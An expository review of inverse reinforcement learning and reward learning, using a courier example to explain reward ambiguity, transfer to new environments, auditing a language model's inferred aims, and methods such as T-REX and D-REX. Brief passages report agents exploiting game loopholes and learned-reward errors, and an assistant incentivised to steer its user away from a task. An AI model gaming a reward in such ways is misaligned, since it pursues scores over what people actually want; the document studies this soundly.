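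If so, asking people what they want won't remove the bias, but they wouldn't necessarily endorse it on reflection. A reader might say no to every tweet from the other side and still think, when she considers her reading as a whole, that she ought to see some of them. A quick answer about one tweet is closer to reflection than a click is, but it isn't the same as reflection.

### Norms suited to a role

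Tan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems that assist people across many parts of life. They think a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role, like those people expect a good doctor or assistant to meet. Their ideal assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. It still learns her preferences, but the standards determine how it uses them.

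They argue that developers already train language models this way but call it learning human preferences. The people who compare answers usually judge which is more helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which they would personally enjoy. These judgments can differ from what people enjoy. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted short stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should reproduce them.

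Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment with something like this approach. Researchers compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one they designed, over two months and about 20 million posts. Their feed gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive dialogue. It reduced people's exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform. This suggests that a feed can follow a standard its designers chose and still be pleasant to use, at least over two months.

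The designers still have to justify their choice of standard. Tan and colleagues think that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, and they expect these to differ between systems. A machine that learns a standard from people's judgements can also learn it incorrectly, just as it can with a preference. Replacing preferences with standards changes what the learned reward has to match, but it doesn't make an inaccurate reward safe to optimise.

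### What is left to match

For many tasks, people's preferences may be definite enough to match. Tan and colleagues themselves accept a single numerical reward for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The courier weighs parking against time every morning. Software can plan her route even if she has no settled view on liberty and security.

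Such a reward is reliable only within its own context, and adding up rewards from different contexts can give a system bad incentives. Suppose an assistant can earn up to 10 for helping with a tax return and up to 50 for choosing a film. An assistant that tries to maximise the total has a reason to talk its user out of doing her taxes. Tan and colleagues suggest training a system to do its best within each context without ranking the contexts against one another, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

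Reflection offers a standard for broader questions, and it doesn't require people to have a stored list of values. A long column of figures has a correct total even if nobody has added it up. Similarly, there could be a fact about what someone would want if she were better informed and had thought longer, even if she has never considered the question. Tan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention, which gives more weight to carefully considered decisions. They think this might also rule out some absurd explanations of behaviour that favouring simple explanations can't.

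The analogy with addition holds only if careful reflection would reach the same answer however it proceeded. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a person in the ideal conditions for judging, or correct her ordinary answers well enough to make those conditions unnecessary. Some changes in preference also don't come from better information. Someone may practise an art in order to learn to love it, or take up a new way of life, and neither her earlier nor her later self is mistaken about the facts. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably through such changes without a theory of whose preferences should count.

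## What behaviour reveals about a reward, and whether it transfers

Parking and minutes are about as definite as preferences get, so suppose the courier does have a true reward for trading them off and acts on it exactly as the behavioural model assumes. Even if her employer has an unlimited log of her routes, several rewards will fit it, and the software has to use one of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this ambiguity as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. They also show that anything an analyst computes from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so a cleverer algorithm can't remove the ambiguity without different data or further assumptions.

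### Changes to a reward that behaviour doesn't show

One such change is potential shaping. It attaches a number Φ(*s*) to every situation, pays the agent for arriving there and charges it for leaving:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any route, the payments and charges cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Only the amount subtracted for leaving the starting point remains, and it is the same for every route from the depot. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Φ is 10 at a certain bridge and 0 everywhere else. Under the new reward, the courier gains 9 on reaching the bridge and loses 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 9, so her incentive to cross the bridge is unchanged. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment dynamics.

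Reward can also move between the possible results of an action. When the courier decides whether to take an action, only its average reward matters, so two rewards produce the same behaviour if

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

for every situation and action. This is redistribution over next states. One result can gain as long as another loses in proportion to its probability, and a result that never happens can have any reward at all.

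Finally, multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies, so someone who always takes the best action will behave the same before and after the scaling. Under the Boltzmann model, though, doubling every reward makes the courier pick the better street more reliably, so we can infer the scale from her behaviour if we know β. If we don't know β, we can infer only the product of β and the scale.

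### Agreeing on the best policy, or on all of them

Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 to the courier, and a learned reward scores them 10, 0 and 9. Software that finds the top-scoring route gives her the best one. Software that stops searching early and returns the runner-up gives her a route worth 0, when her true second choice is worth 9. A learned reward that has the same best policy as hers may therefore be adequate for one use and dangerous for another, whereas one that ranks all policies as she does is safe for both.

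Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. If the rewards need only share the same best policies, they can differ in almost any other way, as long as both give the same best actions in each situation.

Data from a Boltzmann-rational courier determine the whole ranking in the environment where she produced them. How often she prefers one street to another shows how much better it is, so the only ambiguity left is shaping and redistribution, which don't affect the ranking there. The same holds for the closely related model that economists use. If a courier never makes a mistake, her choices show which action is best but not by how much. In general they determine only the best policy, and only if she takes every best action at least sometimes. If two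 streets are equally good and she always drives down the same one, nobody can tell from the log whether the other is just as good or far worse.

Skalse and Abate use STARC distances to bound worst-case regret. To calculate one, they remove shaping and redistribution from both rewards, rescale them to a standard size and compare them. In the version they mainly use, the result is between 0 and 1. For a single choice among three streets worth 3, 2 and 1, the first step amounts to subtracting the average, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. A learned reward of 30, 20 and 10 is at distance 0 from the true reward. One of 3, 1 and 2, which has the right winner but the wrong runner-up, is at 0.5, and one of 1, 2 and 3 is at 1. A large distance guarantees that some choice that looks good on the learned reward would do badly on the true one.

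### When the environment changes

The courier rings the bell at a flat where the customer and a flatmate are equally likely to answer. She doesn't mind which of them it is, so her true reward is 1 either way. Her alternative is a parcel locker, worth 0.5. Now take a learned reward of 10 if the customer answers and −8 if the flatmate does. Its average is

$$0.5\times 10+0.5\times(-8)=1,$$

so it fits her behaviour perfectly and correctly recommends ringing the bell. Then the customer starts going out more, and answers only 45% of the time. The learned reward now values the bell at

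$$0.45\times 10+0.55\times(-8)=0.1,$$

and the software sends the courier to the locker. Ringing the bell is still worth 1 to her, so her regret is 0.5.

If the learned reward is more extreme, a smaller change in the customer's habits is enough to make the advice wrong. Suppose the learned reward for ringing the bell is 1 + *c* when the customer answers and 1 − *c* when they don't. If the customer answers half the time, these average 1 for any *c*. If that share falls to 0.5 − δ, the learned value of the bell becomes 1 − 2*c*δ, which is below the locker's 0.5 once *c* exceeds 1/(4δ). With rewards of 10 and −8, the advice is wrong when the customer answers less than about 47.2% of the time. With 301 and −299, a fall from 50% to 49.9% is enough.

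Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount rate changes. The reward of 9 for reaching the bridge and the later deduction of 10 cancel only at γ = 0.9. An employer who plans further ahead, at γ = 0.95, values the pair at 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, which gives them a false reason to avoid the bridge. If Φ is 1,000 at the bridge instead of 10, the false penalty is 50, which could outweigh everything the courier cares about.

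Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem of changed dynamics with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right or on either of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. The average reward for this move is 1 if every landing gives 1, and also if landing directly to the right gives −1 and either diagonal gives 2. On ground that isn't slippery, the robot always lands directly to the right, so the first reward encourages moving right and the second punishes it.

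Their general theorem covers any change in dynamics, even a small one that affects only one situation. Whatever the true reward is, the rewards that fit the original data include pairs that rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders in the new environment, so at least one reward in each pair must be far from the true one. The same holds for any change in the discount rate, as long as actions have some influence on what happens next. Both results apply whether the data come from Boltzmann-rational or optimal behaviour.

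### Ruling out the bad fits

One could reply that the theorem shows only that some terrible reward fits the data, not that a reasonable algorithm would infer it. An algorithm that favours small rewards, for instance, would infer 1 and 1 rather than 10 and −8.

This reply is persuasive, but the preference for small rewards has to suit the person. Perhaps the courier adores the customer and can't stand the flatmate, and her true values are 10 and −8. At 45%, she would then rather use the locker, but software that had assumed 1 and 1 would keep sending her to the door, at a regret of 0.4 each time. Skalse and Abate make the general point that restricting the class of rewards can remove the ambiguity, but only if the true reward belongs to the class and the algorithm always picks from it. They add that if these conditions only probably hold, the guarantee can still probably hold. For example,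 if true rewards usually have low complexity and the algorithm looks for rewards of low complexity, the guarantee only needs to hold within that class.

An obvious restriction is to let the reward depend on the situation and the action, but not on what happens next. Redistribution is then impossible. This helps less than it seems to, because "the customer has opened the door" can be a situation in its own right. Suppose a learned reward adds some amount to everything the courier might do once the customer has opened the door, and subtracts the same amount from everything she might do once the flatmate has. Neither change affects how she behaves at the open door, and while the two are equally likely to answer, the changes also cancel when she decides whether to ring. Skalse and Abate note this remaining ambiguity, which is potential shaping averaged over the possible results of each action:

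$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Because the average depends on the dynamics, the cancellation fails when the dynamics change.

In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues presented adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method explicitly meant to learn rewards that transfer to new dynamics. Like Ho and Ermon's method, it trains a discriminator, but it separates a reward that depends only on the situation from a shaping term that can absorb the rest. Even so, in the doorbell example, a reward that depends only on the situation can still contain the false preference for the customer over the flatmate, because chance decides which of them answers.

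### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Watching the courier after the customer's habits have changed settles the matter. Let *x* be her reward when the customer answers and *y* her reward when the flatmate does, and take the locker's 0.5 as known. How often she rings the bell shows what ringing is worth to her, so the two periods give two equations:

$$0.5x+0.5y=1,\qquad 0.45x+0.55y=1.$$

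The only solution is *x* = *y* = 1. With β = 1, a courier whose true values were 10 and −8 would ring 62% of the time before the change and 40% after it, whereas the real courier still rings 62% of the time.

With finite data, the two environments must also differ enough. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.05(*x* − *y*) on the left, so any error in the estimated worth of ringing becomes an error twenty times as large in *x* − *y*. If the customer had answered only 10% of the time in the second period, the error would be only 2.5 times as large.

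Haoyang Cao and colleagues in 2021, and Paul Rolland and colleagues in 2022, proved general versions of this result. If an analyst knows exactly how the demonstrator behaves in environments with sufficiently different dynamics, that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. Two environments can be enough. In 2024, Andreas Schlaginhaufen and Maryam Kamgarpour gave conditions under which a reward learned from demonstrations transfers to a new environment. Roughly, the new environment must not depend on parts of the reward that behaviour in the old ones didn't reveal.

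In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose environments when demonstrations are expensive. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their algorithm first tries each available environment. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment expected to give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

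They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of situations and actions, and that the expert follows the economists' version of the Boltzmann model with a known β. Once the first phase has collected enough information, the loss from using the learned reward in an environment *P*, after *N* demonstrations, is at most about

$$\frac{C}{N}+B(P),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The constant *C* depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the available environments can reveal, and not on how many environments there are. Doubling the demonstrations halves this part of the bound. *B*(*P*) covers whatever matters in *P* but has no effect on behaviour in any of the available environments. It is zero for the environments the algorithm can choose from, but elsewhere it may be large, and further demonstrations in the same environments do nothing to reduce it.

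The experiments used small random environments with 20 situations and five actions. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations, either from a set of ten environments or from one of the ten, and recorded its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of training set, one in which all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and one in which some were very similar to each other and others were unlike the rest. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

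| Method | Similar degrees of difference | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, most informative environment each time | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, each in turn and then the most informative | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy imitating experts in many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

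In these tests, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than copying the expert's actions. This goes against a common reason for learning rewards, that they carry over to new conditions when policies don't. Learned rewards had an advantage only when the demonstrations came from several environments. With enough variety among those environments, even a single imitating policy came fairly close to the best rewards, though it fell well behind when the differences between environments were uneven.

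An algorithm that chose the most informative of 100 random mazes for each demonstration did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When the expert can't reach any goal, it wanders at random, which shows that it values all the squares it can reach equally.

These conditions are favourable because the environments are tiny and the software that produced the demonstrations followed the assumed behavioural model exactly. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who depart from the model, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

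### Transfer from a single environment

Sometimes the only demonstrations come from a different environment from the one where the system has to work. For example, drivers may have given demonstrations on a closed test track, while the system has to drive on city streets. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner has expert demonstrations from the original environment and records of how the new one responds to actions, whether or not an expert took them. The dynamics, the discount rate and the amount of randomness in behaviour may all differ between the two.

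Hao and colleagues handle the ambiguity with a normalisation, in which the analyst fixes the reward of some reference behaviour in every situation. For example, the analyst might set the reward for giving no treatment to a known value for every patient. Only one reward then fits the demonstrations. In the doorbell example, the analyst might assume that handing over a parcel is worth the same whoever opens the door, which excludes 10 and −8.

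Hao and colleagues' guarantees concern the normalised reward, so whether they apply to the true reward depends on that assumption. They say their paper is "not about resolving all reward ambiguities" but about the statistics of transfer once somebody has chosen a normalisation. If the normalisation is wrong, the learned reward can differ from the true one by the averaged shaping described above, which cannot be detected in the old environment but can mislead in the new one.

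Given a correct normalisation, the usual method estimates the reward from the demonstrations and then plans in the new environment as if that estimate were exact. Any error in fitting the demonstrations carries over into the planning. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, which cancels the main effect of such fitting errors, although errors about the dynamics remain. Their bound on the squared error in estimated values falls with the square root of the amount of data, and their bound on regret falls with the fourth root. Halving the guaranteed regret therefore takes about 16 times as much data from both environments. This rate is much slower than Villin and colleagues' rate, but the assumptions differ. Hao and colleagues can't choose where the expert performs, and they need the data to cover the situations a good policy would visit in the new environment.

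They tested the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments, and created the new environment by changing how patients respond. With 2,500 expert episodes from the original environment and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the new one, the average squared error in the value of a patient's state was 83.4 for the two-step method and 6.7 for the joint method. Regret differed little, at 0.171 for the two-step method and 0.168 for the joint method. The two-step method therefore badly misjudged how well patients would do, but chose treatments almost as good as the joint method's.

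Another variant of the joint method also reached a regret of 0.168. Its reward had a squared error of 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-step method, yet it led to slightly better treatment. STARC distances are meant to avoid this kind of mismatch.

### Reading a language model's aims from its outputs

The demonstrator can also be a machine, such as a language model. Researchers who worry about what a model is in effect optimising want to infer it from the model's outputs, so they can predict what the model will do in untested conditions.

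*IR³* (2026) describes a method that compares a model's outputs before and after training on human preferences. If training with a penalty on drift has reached its optimum, the reweighting formula can be turned round to recover the reward of an answer *z* to a prompt *x*, with β again the price of drift:

$$r(x,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(z\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

If training made one answer eight times as likely and left another answer to the same prompt unchanged, the reward for the first is higher by β log 8, or about 2.1β. The term *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare answers to that prompt, and we can't recover it from the outputs. This is harmless for a model that only answers the prompt it is given. It would matter for a model that could influence which prompts come next, because we can't tell from the outputs whether a high-scoring answer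 to one prompt has a higher reward than a high-scoring answer to another.

This calculation is infeasible over all possible texts, so the method trains a network to distinguish the trained model's answer from several by the starting model. *IR³* acknowledges that the result is still ambiguous and aims only for a reward that faithfully explains how the outputs changed.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using a classifier's score as the reward, so they knew the true reward. They tried to recover it from pairs of short outputs, one from before this training and one from after. Each candidate reward was a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text. They added the data in five rounds, and the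 distribution narrowed with each.

Bou and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by training the original model on them. With the first-round reward, the model learned to produce repetitive, off-topic text that broke off abruptly. This text avoided toxic words but was useless. With the rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, and the text stayed coherent. The first-round reward, which still had many rivals, was therefore unsafe to train on, even though it was inferred from the model's real behaviour.

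The narrowing shows that the data settle the weights, but only if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. In a separate comparison, analysing the data in successive rounds narrowed the distribution far more than a single round did, but predicted the model's choices about equally well. The method was also weaker for the subtler aim of helpfulness, where the inferred reward identified the trained model's answer in only about 73% of pairs. The method's uncertainty does rise sharply for texts unlike those in the data, so an auditor can at least see where not to trust it.

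*Learning from Failures* (2025) describes another way to reduce the ambiguity, which is to concentrate on pairs of outputs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. These pairs best distinguish between the remaining candidate rewards. The method resembles Villin and colleagues' search for informative environments, but it uses existing outputs instead of creating new conditions.

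The transfer theorems suggest that an auditor needs to observe the model's behaviour under new conditions. A reward inferred from a chatbot's ordinary answers may summarise those answers well. But giving the model new tools changes the dynamics, and having it plan further ahead is like changing the discount rate. Under either change, rewards that fitted the old answers equally well can make opposite actions optimal.

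Even knowing the reward may not be enough to predict what an AI system will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows what the system is maximising and has seen the result of every action in its usual environment. The system predicts those results correctly, but the observer doesn't know what it believes about their causes.

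In their example, the system chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%. Some patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Under one causal model that fits all the data, A would now work for 80% of these patients and B for 20%. Under another that fits equally well, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, or therefore which treatment it will choose. The data do narrow the range for A's believed advantage over B, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8.

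Bellot and colleagues prove that watching the system in several environments can narrow such a range, sometimes enough to guarantee that it won't take a particular action. If the system learns that its environment will change but not how, we can't rule anything out from its past behaviour.

They also relax the assumption that the observer knows the system's aim. Suppose the system has learned an aim that only correlates with the patients' health. If a healthy result satisfies this aim at least 90% of the time, A's believed advantage can lie anywhere between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how this aim relates to health, the range is −1 to 1 again, and no amount of watching the system in its usual environment can narrow it.

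## Whether a learned reward can outdo its demonstrators

An employer who can't recover the courier's reward may still be able to find her better routes. The new policy π only has to be worth more to her than her own policy π<sub>E</sub>. If her reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w*\* and discounted totals μ as in Abbeel and Ng's work, the improvement is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)=w^*\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big).$$

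The employer needs to know that this number is positive, which requires less information than knowing *w*\*. But the log of her routes isn't enough to establish even that, because, as Christiano argued, it doesn't separate her mistakes from her values. Methods that outdo their demonstrators therefore need information beyond the demonstrations.

### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assumed that the designer knows the sign of every feature, meaning whether more of it is better or worse, other things being equal. After reversing the bad features, the designer can take all the weights to be zero or more, and scale them to add up to 1. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, the opponent picks the weights that make ψ look worst next to the expert,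 and the learner maximises its lead in that worst case:

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\psi)-\mu_E\big).$$

Syed and Schapire proved that, with enough demonstrations, their algorithm finds a policy worth at least *J*(π<sub>E</sub>) + *v*\* − ε, where *v*\* is never negative.

The courier's totals were 6 for parking and 3 for quiet streets. The policy that overdoes the parking gets 9 and 1, and the one that favours quiet streets gets 3 and 8. If the designer knows that the courier likes both features, the software can follow the parking policy on 62% of rounds and the quiet policy on the rest, for totals of about 6.7 and 3.7. Both are 0.69 higher than the courier's own totals, so she gains 0.69 whatever her weights are. With true weights of 0.8 and 0.2, her value rises from 5.4 to about 6.1. The parking policy alone would be worth 7.4, but choosing it would require knowing that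 she cares mostly about parking.

The guarantee depends on knowing the sign of every feature's weight. If she might either like or dislike quiet streets, the opponent can put all the weight on that feature, with whichever sign is worse for the learner, and the guaranteed gain falls to zero. Syed and Schapire point out that entering every feature with both signs makes their method mimic the demonstrator again. They recommend this for any feature whose effect the designer is unsure of.

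They tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. One demonstrator drove fast, ignored other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate, while the new algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator deliberately drove badly, going slowly, hitting cars 2.23 times per second and repeatedly leaving the road. From this driver, the new algorithm learned to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. It learned the same behavior without any demonstrations, so its improvement on the bad driver apparently came entirely from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and crashes are bad.

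### Ranked demonstrations

A designer can't always list the features that matter, but someone may be able to rank several attempts by quality. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that learns from such rankings. T-REX trains a neural network to score situations so that higher-ranked demonstrations get higher totals, using the Bradley–Terry formula to link totals to rankings. It then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the learned score.

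Suppose the courier's rounds are ranked, and the better ones have fewer bad parking spots. A reward that penalises bad spots fits the ranking, and the best policy for that reward may have fewer of them than any round she drove. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, but the ranking rules it out because it scores every round the same.

T-REX still needs somebody to rank the demonstrations. D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produces the rankings automatically. It first trains a clone of the demonstrator and then makes the clone act at random some of the time. In the video-game tests, the share of random actions ranged from 2% to 100%. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, on the assumption that the demonstrator does better than chance and that added noise makes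 the clone steadily worse.

Both teams used demonstrations from partly trained game-playing programs and took the game's score as the true reward. The T-REX team gave the network 12 ranked demonstrations per game and hid the score display from it. The table shows average scores from the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration given to T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration given to D-REX | D-REX |
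|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games, and also with two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". T-REX also beat its best demonstration with those two robots, but fell below it in one of two tests with a four-legged robot, where the learned reward tracked the true reward less closely.

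The enormous Q\*bert scores are weak evidence that the learned rewards were accurate. T-REX's learned reward for that game predicted the true score poorly, but the policy happened on a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations had included. D-REX's policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This is a huge improvement in the game's score, but might not be an improvement to someone who wanted the game played as intended.

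T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games when the rankings came from paid workers, who compared videos of the demonstrations and judged only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game. With correctly ranked demonstrations by human novices, T-REX clearly beat the best human at Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not at Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pac-Man.

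### When extrapolation is safe

The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. A simpler version assumes that the learned reward is wrong by at most *e* in any situation. Over a whole route, errors can then overstate the chosen policy's return by at most *e*/(1 − γ) and understate the best policy's return by at most the same amount. The policy that maximises the learned reward therefore has regret of at most 2*e*/(1 − γ), and it beats any demonstrator whose regret is larger than that. The paper's full condition adds a term for how far the learner's feature totals are from those of the truly best policy.

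The courier's regret was 2, because the parking policy would have been worth 2 more to her than her own. With γ = 0.9, software that maximises the learned reward perfectly is sure to beat her if *e* is below 0.1. The worse the demonstrator, the larger the error can be. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Q\*bert shows. It is hard to meet because it limits the error everywhere, including in situations nobody demonstrated.

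D-REX can remove clumsiness, but it cannot detect a habit. If the courier always takes a slow street from habit, her clone takes it too, and a noisier clone takes it less often. The slow street then appears mostly in the runs that D-REX ranks highest, so the learned reward will tend to favour it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises further doubts, noting that performance may not fall steadily with added noise in more complex tasks, and that an agent trained on a fixed learned reward may reach situations missing from the demonstrations.

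### Judging instead of demonstrating

People can also supply the missing information while the machine is learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed non-experts pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. The agent learned Atari games and simulated robot movements without access to the true reward, using human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours. The judges didn't have to perform the task, so their skill at it didn't limit how well the agent could do.

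*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined such comparisons with expert demonstrations. Its agents beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games and surpassed human performance in two, but in some cases they exploited errors in the learned reward. According to the T-REX paper, this approach often did significantly worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of comparisons, because its training also favoured the demonstrator's own actions.

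A comparison records which clip is better but not why. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead attach written comments to demonstrations. The comments describe the progress so far, the mistakes and how to correct them. This method outperformed strong imitation baselines in navigation, object handling and games. In the courier's case, a comment such as "you took this street out of habit" would directly give the reason for her choice, which can't be determined from her log.

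### Several imperfect demonstrators

A firm may have no excellent courier, only several who each know part of the city. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show how a learner can combine them if somebody can put an upper limit on each one's regret. Let *d<sub>k</sub>* be the occupancy measure of demonstrator *k* and ε<sub>*k*</sub> her declared limit. A reward *r* is feasible if nobody exceeds her limit under it:

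$$\mathcal R=\bigcap_{k}\Big\{r:\ \max_{d}\,r\cdot d\;-\;r\cdot d_k\le \varepsilon_k\Big\}.$$

Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set, and the true reward stays in it if the declared limits are correct. Kim and colleagues use the gap to measure what remains to be learned. The gap is the largest regret that the truly best policy *d*\* would have under any reward still in the set. If the gap is zero, *d*\* is optimal under every remaining reward, though other policies may tie with it.

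They prove two guarantees. One applies when some demonstrator, or some mixture of them, behaves almost like the best policy:

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\big\{\|d-d^*\|_1+\varepsilon\big\},$$

where *d* ranges over mixtures of the demonstrators and ε is the corresponding mixture of their limits. Under a feasible reward, the mixture's regret is at most ε, and moving from *d* to *d*\* changes the value by at most the distance between them, because rewards here lie between 0 and 1.

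The other guarantee doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal. Suppose a courier's declared limit on regret is 10 points. Under one candidate reward, she is 8 points below the truly best policy, which is 3 points below some absurd policy. She would be 11 points below the absurd policy, which is over her limit, so the learner can discard that candidate. The gap is at most δ if the demonstrators together rule out in this way every reward on which the truly best policy has regret above δ. This requires tight limits. For each such reward, the demonstrator who rules it out must have a limit within δ of her regret under some reward that makes the truly best policy optimal.

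Methods that fit a single reward to everybody's choices can fail where the feasible-set method works. Suppose one careful courier takes the better of two streets 99% of the time, with a declared limit of 0.01, and nine careless colleagues always take the worse one, with a limit of 1. Rewards can differ by at most 1, so the careless couriers' limit rules nothing out. A maximum-entropy method that uses β = 1 for everyone scores the worse street higher by the full 1, because it is chosen about 90% of the time. The feasible-set method allows the worse street to score at most 0.0101 higher, because any larger lead would put the careful courier over her limit. Kim and colleagues prove that assigning a lower β to careless demonstrators doesn't remove the problem, because enough of them can still outweigh the careful one.

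Ranking methods can have the same kind of constant error even when every comparison is correct. In Kim and colleagues' example, one demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two nearly always take the second, and one always takes the third. The data rank each of the others above the last demonstrator, but don't include a comparison between the best demonstrator and the two mediocre ones. The ranking method gives all the reward to the second action. The example is somewhat unfair to the ranking method, because the feasible-set method is also given the fact that the best demonstrator's regret is zero. One more comparison, between the best demonstrator and a mediocre one, could have given the ranking method the same information.

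Kim and colleagues tested their method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that can save a traveller many steps. Demonstrators ignored any portal they didn't know about. The table gives the average regret of the truly best policy under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

| What the demonstrators knew | Number of demonstrators | Feasible sets | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knew one more portal than the last | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
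| | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| Each knew a single, different portal | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last demonstrator in the upper half of the table knew every portal, so a good result there is unsurprising. In the lower half, no demonstrator knew more than one portal, yet the new method still came close to a reward that fits the best policy. Maximum entropy barely improved as demonstrators were added, because it was imitating more poor demonstrators.

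They also trained a language model of 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder for the rest. The learned score ranked a fully correct solution above one with a single wrong tool 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy score averaged 32%, worse than chance. The test shows that the learned score can be used to identify better solutions than the demonstrators gave, but they did not train a policy on it, so whether a model would learn to write such solutions is untested.

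The method's main weakness is that someone has to set the limits. If the employer doesn't know how far the couriers fall short, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

### When judging is easier than producing

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. A reward model trained on the same comparisons can't contain more information than they do about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that, under idealised conditions, training with or without a reward model produces the same policy. Yet in practice, training with a reward model usually works better.

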